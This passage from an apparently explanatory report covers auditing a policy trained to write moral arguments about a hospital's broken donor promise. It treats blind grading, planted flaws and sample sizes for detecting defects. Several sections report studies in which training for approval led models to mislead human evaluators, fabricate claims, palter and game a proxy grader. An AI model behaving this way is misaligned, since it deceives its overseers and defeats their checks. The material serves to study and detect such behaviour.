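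Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found the opposite bias in *A moral Turing test*. Their readers saw yes-or-no judgments on moral and everyday cases, each with a short justification, and guessed whether a person or a GPT-3.5 model had written each one. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a later one. In dilemmas like Push, they agreed more often with the machines' answers than with the human ones, but less often with answers they believed a machine had written.

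This doesn't prove that the belief lowered agreement. Readers formed their own beliefs about the source, and some may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. Meincke and colleagues provide better evidence of causation because they randomly chose which lay participants in their main study would learn the sources. Disclosing the sources lowered the share of choices in which participants preferred GPT-4's advice from 53.7% to 46.8%.

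Removing the obvious clues does not fully hide that a machine wrote an answer. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier report of their experiments, Garcia and colleagues shortened one model's answers and added typing errors to match the human answers in both respects. Readers still identified the source more often than chance, though less than 60% of the time. One remaining clue was that human writers used the first person more often. Readers also still agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written.

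Specialists can also mistake a machine's writing for a philosopher's. In an experiment published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten questions, and experts on his work tried to pick each of his answers out of a set of five, the other four written by the model. They succeeded about half the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so this result is not a guide to how well experts would detect the writing of current models.

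Philosophers who edit or referee for journals now have to judge whether a language model wrote a submission as part of their ordinary work. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do*, one referee reports becoming completely convinced within about 20 minutes that a language model had written most or all of a paper, but the journal's editor was not convinced. The post advises referees to pause in such cases, because the suspicion may unfairly lower their opinion of the paper.

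But some of the signs that make philosophers suspicious are also real faults. In the discussion below the post, the philosopher Daniel Greco says that the papers he suspects of being machine-written often go on for pages and say very little. Kenny Easwaran, an editor who is open to publishing good machine-written work, had suspected about a dozen submissions and found only one of them promising enough to send to a referee. Telling auditors to ignore anything that looks machine-made could therefore make them miss padding they should penalise.

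Easwaran is also on the judging committee of the 2026 AI Philosophy Competition, along with David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and others. Entrants could submit up to three essays, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. Submissions closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The results should show what philosophers think of the best machine-written essays. They will be less useful for measuring bias, because the judges know that AI wrote most of every entry and have no human essays to compare them with. Entrants also choose what to submit, whereas an audit has to measure a model's typical output.

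### Precautions for the panel

When the hospital's two batches of arguments, from before and after training, are mixed without labels, the philosophers can't mark the later batch up because they expect improvement, or down because they expect reward hacking. A general dislike of machine writing matters less, since one model wrote both batches and the dislike would lower both averages. The dislike becomes a problem if training makes the later arguments look more machine-made.

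To check whether the precaution worked, the developers can ask the philosophers, after they finish grading, to guess which batch each argument came from. If the batches are the same size and about half the guesses are right, the precaution probably worked. If 80% are right, it failed. That alone would not prove the grades biased, because the philosophers may have recognised the later arguments by a real change in quality.

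Each philosopher should also read the arguments in a different random order. If they all read the earlier batch first, an effect of reading order would look like an effect of training. When they compare arguments in pairs, the order within each pair should be random too. If they prefer the trained policy's argument in 62% of pairs when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average, 56%, is a fair estimate of their preference, and the 12-point difference is due to order.

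Random order doesn't help much if the policy has learned to write the same argument repeatedly. The thirtieth version will seem stale wherever it falls in the order, and most of the stale ones will come from the later batch. The philosophers could take breaks and read other cases in between, but someone who has read 200 arguments about one hospital will still be harder to impress than someone who has read one.

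Everyone should see the same description of the case, so that its wording affects both batches equally. The wording of the arguments may still differ. For example, one may include the claim that redirecting the money would save 40 patients, and another the claim that keeping the promise would let 40 patients die. Removing that difference would require rewriting the arguments.

Removing headings, bold type and bullet points stops a tidy layout from raising a grade and takes away some clues about which batch an argument came from. A word limit prevents readers from mistaking length for thoroughness, but the developers should impose it when the policy writes, because cutting the text afterwards could remove a premise that the argument needs or padding that deserves a lower grade. An editing model might also repair a bad inference. A word limit can also hide faults. The medical policy's answers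 nearly tripled in length during training, and an audit of short answers would have missed much of the damage.

Repeating some arguments measures how consistent each philosopher is. If 20 of the 200 appear twice, a philosopher needs a little over three extra hours. When her errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the difference between her two grades has a standard deviation of

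$$\sigma_d=\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error in a single grade. If $\sigma_d$ is 0.14, $\sigma_e$ is about 0.10. She may remember her first grade and repeat it, which would make her look more consistent than she is, so the copies should be several days apart.

Showing readers the same argument again can still miss an effect of wording. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people who answer differently when the wording changes may have stable intuitions that contradict each other. Such a reader would give the same grade every time she saw the same text. The developers would have to reword some of the repeated arguments to find the contradiction, for instance by counting deaths instead of lives saved, while keeping the reasoning the same, and check whether the grades change.

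Finally, the panel could read some arguments by human philosophers, mixed in with the rest. Panellists who know that a person may have written an argument have less reason to treat every odd phrase as a machine's mistake. The human arguments also show how this panel grades competent work. They should have the same word limit and defend the same range of conclusions as the others. But raters in Cooper and colleagues' study could often tell which critiques a model had written, and philosophers who recognise a colleague's style may read that argument more generously.

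The developers can measure the panel's bias against machine-written arguments by setting aside 40 more arguments, half of them written by humans, and truthfully labelling the source of a random half of each kind. If labelled machine arguments get lower grades than unlabelled ones, and labelled human arguments don't, the panel is probably marking arguments down because machines wrote them. The test should come after the main grading, so that the philosophers don't learn from the labels how to recognise machine arguments. With only ten arguments in each group, it would detect only a large bias.

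## What an audit can detect when nobody knows the right answer

Even if a panel guards against the effects of reading order, polished prose and its own suspicions, it may have no answer key. The philosophers can still find faults in an argument about the donor's money, though some kinds of fault are much easier to establish than others.

### Four classes of flaw

An auditor can check some flaws outright. This argument has two of them:

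> The directors are responsible for the hospital's money. Responsible people put money where it does the most good. W. D. Ross himself held that a promise has no force once breaking it would do more good. So the directors should fund the emergency department.

"Responsible" means "in charge of" in the first sentence and "conscientious" in the second, so the inference fails. The third sentence reverses the view of Ross, a British moral philosopher, who held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a promise can bind even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Philosophers with opposite views on promising should agree that these are errors once someone points them out, and the same is true of logically invalid steps and invented citations.

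Someone has to check the cited work, though. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted misreported citations, wrong numbers and other errors in recent scientific papers, then ran twelve automatic reviewers on them. On the astrophysics papers, the only reviewer required to fetch and read the cited work caught 47% of the citation errors. No other reviewer caught more than 27%, although several found about 80% of the wrong numbers. Philosophers may also miss a misreported view of Ross's if they rely on memory.

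Other flaws take skilled reading:

> The money now belongs to the hospital, so the directors may spend it where it saves the most lives. Some will object that the donor gave it because of the directors' promise. This is a serious concern, and the directors should reflect on it. But patients in the emergency department need help today.

The argument includes a respectful description of an objection but no answer to it. Its first sentence also depends on an unstated premise, that owning money frees people from their promises about how to spend it. Few readers would accept that premise if they saw it written down. A father who has promised to spend his salary on his daughter's college still owns the salary, but he is also still bound by his promise.

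Models seem more lenient than experts about such flaws. Claude Opus 4 praised the critique that found a hidden "ought" in the wrong premise about Aunt Dahlia. In *The Counterexample Game*, a model judge accepted about twice as many counterexamples to philosophical definitions as the human experts.

An argument can also be clear, valid and disputed:

> A promise binds only while keeping it would cause no deaths. Building the burns unit would cause deaths in the emergency department. So the promise no longer binds the directors.

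The argument has no hidden premises, and its conclusion follows. Philosophers will disagree about the first sentence, and a low grade from one who rejects it mostly reflects her own view of promises.

Finally, some errors escape the whole panel:

> The directors can wrong only people who already exist. Most of the children who will ever need the burns unit have not been born. So the directors may leave those children out of the decision.

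Suppose the argument's first sentence is false but all three panellists believe it. They will agree on a high grade. A fourth philosopher who works on duties to future generations might object, which would at least show that the premise is disputed. But a wrong argument could persuade every living expert, and then no choice of panel would reveal the error.

### Judging the argument instead of the conclusion

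Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the thesis that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than philosophical conclusions, especially for a reader who knows what each side has already said. They concede that the thesis is hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to experience. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Their own raters also had little trouble with disputed conclusions, which supports the thesis.

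This is good evidence that philosophers can agree on which arguments deserve an answer. Whether an argument succeeds is harder to agree on, because the question leads back to the conclusion. If an argument is valid, its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so

$$\Pr(P_1\wedge\dots\wedge P_n)\le \Pr(C)$$

where $P_1$ to $P_n$ are the premises and $C$ is the conclusion. Suppose a philosopher thinks there is a 20% chance that the directors may redirect the money. To be consistent, she can give the combined premises of any valid argument for redirecting it at most a 20% chance of being true. Her colleague, who puts the conclusion at 90%, has much more room to find the same premises plausible. They can agree on every step and still disagree about the argument because they disagree about the hospital.

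In their own example, Cooper and colleagues think a critic of utilitarianism can state the problem of infinite welfare in a form that is hard to dispute. But they write that an objection based on cases like the trolley problem "will always rely on appeals to intuition". Many arguments about the donor's promise will also rely on intuitions.

Even when nobody knows the right answer, philosophers can judge how well an argument supports its conclusion if the reader grants its premises. The panel could give one grade for that and another for the plausibility of the premises, and each panellist could record her own view of the case. If the case is about whether to keep a promise, the grade for reasoning should then vary little between panellists who would keep it and those who would break it. This makes the audit more reliable but narrower, because a policy that learned to argue flawlessly from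 false moral premises would get steadily higher grades for reasoning.

Auditors can sometimes detect a bad conclusion from other signs, such as false statements. In the factual debates of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models made more false and misleading statements when the researchers assigned them a false position. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one, so checking facts would have given an auditor reason to look closely at nearly every misleading conversation. This would have been useful because both human and machine judges agreed less about what was misleading than about any other category. Checking facts helps less with moral arguments, since someone can defend a wrong view of promising without getting any fact wrong.

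### Planted flaws and sound arguments

To test how much a panel of philosophers misses, developers can take arguments that seem good, insert one known flaw into each and mix them in with the rest. The share of these flaws that the panel catches is an estimate of its sensitivity.

*Keep calm and carry on* describes a test of more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Medical researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find most errors.

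*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers with errors that experts had located or described. For some datasets, a model drafted a flawed solution and an expert tried to make the flaw subtler. On graduate-level science questions, the expert aimed to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. For other datasets, experts looked for errors that models had made without being instructed to make any.

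The law questions are the closest to moral argument. Models argued for both answers to each question, and three lawyers independently reviewed every sentence. About a fifth of the sentences drew an objection from only one lawyer, and Recchia and colleagues set these aside as ambiguous. On the remaining sentences, a single lawyer flagged 82% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. But the lawyer's explanation matched the reference explanation for only 59% of the flawed sentences when a Claude model compared the two.

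A reader can object to a bad sentence for the wrong reason. The hospital's developers should therefore count a planted flaw as found only if the philosopher identifies it in her written reason. Otherwise, a philosopher who gives an argument a low grade because she dislikes its conclusion will seem to have caught a flaw she never noticed.

In the hardest test in *FindTheFlaws*, experts read explanations that reached the right verdict about a piece of code through faulty reasoning, and they named the reference error in only 26% of cases. Some of the mismatches may reflect uncertainty about what the error was, but the result suggests that faults are easy to overlook when the conclusion is right. A philosopher who thinks the directors should keep their promise may be too generous to a bad argument for keeping it, so the developers should plant flaws in arguments on both sides.

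A panel could catch every planted flaw by objecting to everything. The audit therefore needs sound arguments too, and the false-flag rate is the share of these that the philosophers wrongly flag. Zubeldia and colleagues included an unaltered copy of every paper for this purpose, and most of their automatic reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. They could not assume the unaltered papers were free of errors, so they checked each objection before calling it false.

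Nobody can certify a contested premise in ethics, so "sound" has to mean something weaker, such as that careful readers outside the grading panel found no bad inference, misreported source, hidden premise or unanswered objection. If those readers and the panel share a blind spot, both will pass the same bad argument.

Auditors' expectations may also affect what they flag. Partway through the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The hospital's developers could tell the panel that only some arguments contain planted flaws, without giving the proportion.

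Planted flaws can make a panel look better than it is, because the person planting them tends to choose obvious ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Frontier models found the basic errors in the first set too easily for the test to be useful, so Litvak made a harder set, partly by deleting important statements. The best single system caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. All seven errors that the systems missed were deletions.

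Several reviewers are better than one if they miss different things, but here they were all weak at noticing omissions. In the hospital case, they might overlook that an argument omits the question of whether the donor would release the directors from their promise. The developers could test for this by removing the reply to an objection from some arguments instead of inserting a mistake.

Reviewers may also react to signs of editing. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, controlled for this with two kinds of altered paper. In one, they broke the link between the results and the claims, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. In the other, they made harmless changes, such as switching between British and American spelling. Breaking the logic had no significant effect on the automatic reviews.

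Later systems did somewhat better on a sample of the same flawed papers. The best reviewer tested in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27%. It noted some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. People may do this too when a fault seems minor, so it would help to have the philosophers list every flaw they notice before they choose a grade.

Even with these precautions, developers can plant only flaws they already recognize. The test can't measure how well a panel judges contested premises or whether it would notice an error that everyone shares.

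### Flaws that training produces

Training may produce flaws that are harder to spot than any a person would think to plant, because a policy rewarded for passing inspection loses its obvious mistakes first.

The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people would approve of, and a second model usually predicts that approval. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program.

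The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more correct. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

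The trained models' wrong answers about the stories were more consistent, used more convincing invented evidence, and contained subtler causal fallacies. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled in the same way.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own training, where nobody intended the flaws. Success on deliberate flaws therefore may not carry over to unintended ones, though we can't infer from this how a philosopher would do, because the detector was a program.

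The main experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the training software had cut the stories short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the policy could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right.

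The three researchers reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's remaining errors would have fooled people more often.

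Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long inputs is common in practice and that withholding the stories imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

Their result is now doubtful as a claim about ordinary RLHF, but the criticised set-up may be the better comparison for moral arguments. A policy given the full story could get more reward by finding the right answer. In the moral case, a policy and its grader can't learn from a longer text whether the directors may break their promise, so sounding right may remain the easier way to score.

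More recent experiments also found that training for approval can damage honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised user satisfaction but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a receiver's beliefs. In one test against a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

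An auditor with enough time can check a fabricated claim by looking it up, but recognising paltering takes more judgment. The hospital's philosophers may therefore catch much of what training produces if they look up sources and have more time than Wen and colleagues' evaluators had.

To make planted flaws more realistic, the developers could take them from the policy's own arguments. A separate team would read 50 late arguments without a time limit, and any flaws it confirmed would go into the panel's test. The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* similarly used errors that GPT-4 had made on difficult questions, and a single clinician flagged only 44% of the flawed answers. The panel's test would still exclude any flaws the separate team missed.

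### Opposing arguments, irrelevant details and critiques

Other tests compare grades with each other instead of checking them against a known flaw. The developers can ask the policy for its best argument on each side of a case. Suppose the philosophers who favour keeping the promise and those who favour breaking it both give an average of 0.75 to the argument for their own side and 0.55 to the other. Their grades then depend partly on whether they agree with the conclusion.

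Arguments for opposite conclusions scored about equally under *MoReBench*'s rubrics. This is less informative than it looks, because if one side of a case really has better reasons, a good grader should score it higher. The policy may also write a weak argument for the side it doesn't favour, which would make the other side look stronger than it is.

Showing readers the arguments for both answers can also make a wrong answer easier to doubt. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 non-experts difficult questions and a model that was right three times out of four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant benefit overall, but the group did better than the others when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online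 became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments for and against an answer, and very high when they saw only arguments for it. Both studies used questions with known answers. In the hospital case, a second argument can reveal considerations the first left out, but nobody can say whether it moves the panel towards the truth.

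Another test changes a morally irrelevant detail of the case, such as whether a donor made his fortune in shipping or textiles. The same argument should get the same score in both versions. If a proxy grader gives it 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the developers can tell that at least one score is wrong, even if they don't know which.

Models often fail this kind of test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that in one insider trading scenario, Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules between 0% and 88.7% of the time, depending on details such as the company's name. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments of everyday conflicts from four models. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, particularly when the model had blamed nobody.

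The output can change without its moral content changing. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), irrelevant details often changed the number of morally relevant features a model listed but mostly not their content. The model might, for example, have split one point into two. Deciding which details are irrelevant also takes moral judgment, because some philosophers think a promise to a donor who has since died is weaker than one to a living donor. And a grader that always prefers redirecting the money will pass the test even if that preference is wrong.

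The panel of philosophers can also grade an argument, read an opponent's critique of it, and grade it again. A large drop in the grade suggests that the critique pointed out something the panel had missed. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts.

A grade may fall simply because the critic spoke last. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models accepted rebuttals more often when they contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. A casually confident rebuttal changed their answers 84.5% of the time. It made them abandon wrong answers only 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

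Philosophers are probably harder to sway, but the developers can check by including critiques they know to be bad. If grades fall by 0.20 after serious critiques and by 0.12 after bad ones, most of the drop after serious critiques may be due to seeing any objection at all. Letting the policy reply would make the test of the argument fairer, but would also give the policy another chance to persuade the panel.

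### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

The philosophers agree if they give the same argument similar grades. Their grades are reliable if grading the arguments again would put them in much the same order. If one philosopher is always stricter than another, both can be reliable without ever agreeing. Agreement and reliability are both different from validity, which is whether the grades measure how good the arguments are.

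The earlier model, in which a rating is real quality plus random error, shows how far these can come apart once it includes an error that the whole panel shares. Philosopher $i$ gives argument $j$ the grade

$$x_{ij}=q_j+b_j+e_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is real quality, $b_j$ is the shared error and $e_{ij}$ is the philosopher's own error. If these are independent, the average grade from $n$ philosophers correlates with real quality at

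$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/n}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that part. A larger panel reduces the last term but does nothing to the shared error.

Suppose three philosophers grade the same arguments, and any two philosophers' grades correlate at 0.8, which would be excellent agreement. If they share no errors, their average grade correlates with real quality at 0.96. If half of the variance their grades share is error, the correlation is 0.68. The grades would be equally consistent in both cases, so no statistical analysis of them could tell the two cases apart.

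Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere. Planted flaws can provide it for bad inferences, false citations and unanswered objections. For contested premises, it is most honest to record who accepted them and who didn't. A more varied panel can also reveal, through disagreement, some errors that a more uniform panel would share. Agreement among a utilitarian, a Kantian and a specialist in duties to future generations is better evidence for the argument about unborn children than agreement among three colleagues who took the same seminar, though the more varied panel could still be wrong.

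## Sampling theory: how many arguments to audit, and at what cost

The number of arguments a panel has to read depends on what the developers want to know. A few dozen may be enough to find one example of a common flaw, but measuring how common the flaw is can take a thousand. Vets have a similar problem when they test part of a herd for a disease, and some of the methods below come from their work.

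### Finding at least one defective argument

Suppose a share $d$ of the policy's arguments are defective, and philosophers who never make mistakes read $n$ of them, chosen at random. Each argument has a chance of $1-d$ of being sound, so all $n$ are sound with probability $(1-d)^n$. The chance of finding at least one defective argument is therefore

$$P=1-(1-d)^n$$

If a fraction $d$ of the arguments is defective and the philosophers read $n$ of them, the chance that they find no defective argument is $(1-d)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives $n=\ln 0.05/\ln(1-d)$. If 5% of the arguments are defective, $n$ is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so the philosophers need to read 59. The table also covers philosophers who notice only 60% of the defective arguments they read.

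| Share defective | Perfect auditors, 80% chance | Perfect auditors, 95% chance | 60% sensitivity, 80% chance | 60% sensitivity, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 53 | 99 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 134 | 249 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 268 | 498 |

The last two columns use $d$ times the sensitivity. If 5% of arguments are defective and the philosophers catch 60% of those, they have a 3% chance of catching a defect in each argument they read.

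The total number of arguments hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. Reading 59 out of 10,000 is about as informative as reading 59 out of the 307,200 that a whole training run can produce. So the audit rate, 2% in the hospital example, is a poor guide to how much an audit can find.

One example may also be too few, because a philosopher who meets a single argument that treats hypothetical consent as actual consent may dismiss it as chance. If 5% of arguments have the flaw, auditors who never miss it need to read 124 arguments to have a 95% chance of finding at least three examples.

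If the panel finds no defects in a random sample of $n$ arguments, the same formula gives an upper limit on the defect rate $d$. The largest $d that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies $(1-d)^n=0.05$. For small $d$, $\ln(1-d)$ is close to $-d$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so $d$ is about $3/n$. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. For 200 arguments the limit is 1.5%, or up to 150 defective arguments among the hospital's 10,000. If the philosophers catch only 60% of defects, the limit rises to 2.5%, or 250 arguments.

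No sample can reduce the limit to zero. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that being certain a population is free of an animal disease would take a perfect test on every member.

### When philosophers also flag sound arguments

These sample sizes hold only if every flag is correct. Suppose instead that the philosophers catch 60% of defective arguments but also flag 10% of sound ones. If they audited 53 arguments and none were defective, the chance of no false flag would be $0.9^{53}$, or 0.4%, so they would almost certainly flag at least one. A single flag would therefore be worthless as a warning, and the developers would have to look at the flag rate.

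With sensitivity $s$ and false-flag rate $f$, the expected flag rate is

$$p=s\,d+f(1-d)$$

If 5% of the arguments are defective, this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 12.5%. If none are, it is 10%. The developers have to tell these two rates apart. The usual formula for the sample size is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is 0.10 and $p_1$ is 0.125. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the defects. The top of the fraction is 0.494 + 0.278, or 0.772, and the bottom is 0.025. Squaring the result gives about 950 arguments, 18 times as many as the 53 that were enough without false flags. The developers would raise the alarm at 111 flags or more.

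*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes the same approach for herds, in which vets tolerate a certain number of positive tests before concluding that a disease is present. The cut-off depends heavily on the false-positive rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a study of pork tapeworm, allowed fewer than 15 positives out of 500 for one test and fewer than 8 for another with fewer false positives. Officials who overestimated a test's false-positive rate could wrongly declare a region free of the parasite.

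The figure of 950 applies if the developers already know that the panel flags exactly 10% of sound arguments. If they have to estimate that rate by giving the panel a comparison batch free of defects, they need about 1,970 arguments in each batch.

Even then, among 200 arguments, the panel would flag about 6 of the 10 defective ones and 19 of the 190 sound ones, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. Developers who deleted every flagged argument would delete mostly sound ones, and those who treated each flag as proof of reward hacking would usually be wrong.

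A second reading of the flagged arguments takes much less work than a larger sample. Suppose another philosopher checks the written reason for each flag and rejects the weak ones, which lowers the false-flag rate to 1% and the sensitivity to 55%. The developers then need about 180 arguments to tell a flag rate of 3.7% from one of 1%, and only about 22 of those would need the second reading. The improvement depends on whether the second philosopher can recognise a bad flag, which is more likely when the flag concerns a misreported source than when it concerns a disputed premise.

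### Correcting the flag rate

The developers can also work backwards from the flag rate to the share of defective arguments. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, by rearranging the equation for $p$. First collect the terms in $d$, which gives $p=f+(s-f)d$. Then subtract $f$ and divide:

$$\hat d=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

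A flag rate of 12.5% corrects to 0.025/0.5, or 5%, so the raw rate overstates the share of defective arguments by a factor of 2.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For this panel, the flag rate is too high when fewer than 20% of arguments are defective and too low when more are.

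The correction removes the bias but increases the sampling error. With 200 arguments, the flag rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 4.7, so the 95% margin is about 9 points, and an estimate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 14%. The closer $s$ is to $f$, the larger the increase, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If a panel caught 40% of defective arguments and flagged 30% of sound ones, each percentage point of error in the flag rate would move the estimate by ten points.

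The flag rate can also fall below the false-flag rate by chance. If the panel flags 18 of 200 arguments, the formula gives −2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers' points were similar, and set negative results to zero. It also accounted for uncertainty in the error rates, which came from 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones.

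The hospital's developers would measure the panel's error rates on planted flaws and on arguments that careful readers had judged sound. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error suggests using far more sound arguments than flawed ones when defects are rare. Nearly all the arguments are then sound, so a small error in the false-flag rate affects the estimate far more than a small error in sensitivity. With 50 test arguments, the best split for this estimate would be roughly 46 sound and 4 flawed. But the developers would learn almost nothing from four planted flaws about which kinds of flaw the panel misses, so they would need to plant more if they also wanted to know that.

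The correction still works if the test set and the policy's output have different shares of flawed arguments. But it requires the panel's error rates to be the same on both, and training may change those rates. Suppose the policy learns to write subtler flaws, so that the share of flawed arguments doubles from 5% to 10% while the panel's sensitivity halves from 60% to 30%. The flag rate is now 12%. Developers who still assume a sensitivity of 60% will estimate that 4% of the arguments are flawed and conclude that the policy has improved slightly.

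### Measuring the proxy–audit gap

Averages need fewer arguments than rare defects do. To estimate the mean proxy–audit gap within a margin of $m$, with 95% confidence, the panel has to grade

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

arguments, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap from one argument to the next. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the margin is ±0.05, this is $11.76^2$, or 139 arguments. Halving the margin takes four times as many, 554. The hospital's 200 arguments give a margin of ±0.04, so the true gap is probably between 0.17 and 0.25.

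The developers care more about how much the gap grew during training, because that excludes ordinary differences in strictness between graders. The growth is the difference between two average gaps, each with its own sampling error. To measure it with a margin of error of ±0.05, the philosophers need to grade 277 arguments from each batch, or 554 in total, which is four times as many as for a single gap.

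All of the hospital arguments concern one case. To draw conclusions about moral argument in general, the developers should sample many cases, because arguments on the same case tend to share the same strengths and faults. Stevenson measures the loss by the design effect,

$$D=1+(b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of items from each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. In his example, surveyors visit 75 households in each village to see whether they still use a donated stove. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so the survey needs nearly 16 times as many households as it would if they were independent. With the same correlation, ten arguments on each of 20 moral cases give a design effect of 2.8, and the 200 arguments are worth about 71 independent ones. One argument on each of 200 cases would avoid the loss, though the philosophers would spend longer reading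 the cases.

### Reading more of the high scorers

If reward hacking is most common among the highest-scoring arguments, a random sample will contain few of the arguments the developers most want to see. The developers can sample more of those arguments and still estimate the overall rate of reward hacking if they correct for how they chose the sample.

Suppose the hospital's philosophers grade 100 of the 1,000 top-scoring arguments and 100 of the other 9,000, chosen at random from each group. They find 12 defective arguments in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw share is 14 out of 200, or 7%, which is too high because top scorers are overrepresented in the sample. Each graded top scorer represents 10 arguments, and each graded argument from the second group represents 90. The estimated total is therefore 12 × 10 + 2 × 90, or 300 defective arguments, which is 3% of 10,000.

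A purely random sample of 200 would have contained about 6 defective arguments instead of 14, but it would have estimated the overall defect rate slightly more precisely, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points instead of 2.6. The additional defective arguments are worth the lost precision if the developers want examples to help them repair the rubric.

Concentrating the audit on 1,000 of the 10,000 arguments becomes a bad plan if the philosophers neglect the other 9,000. If they read only ten of those, each stands for 900 arguments, and finding one more defective argument raises the overall estimate by 9 percentage points. If they read none, weighting can't make up for the missing data.

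*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends this idea by giving each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into two groups. The chance is usually higher where a model's prediction is less certain, and the margins of error remain valid. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between cheap and expensive predictors under one budget. A project could run a cheap grader on every argument, run a better one on the harder cases, and send philosophers mostly the arguments that remain doubtful. After reward hacking, though, the proxy grader may be most certain about the arguments it misgrades, so disagreement with a second grader not used in training is a safer guide to which arguments to audit.

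### Combining a few expert grades with many machine scores

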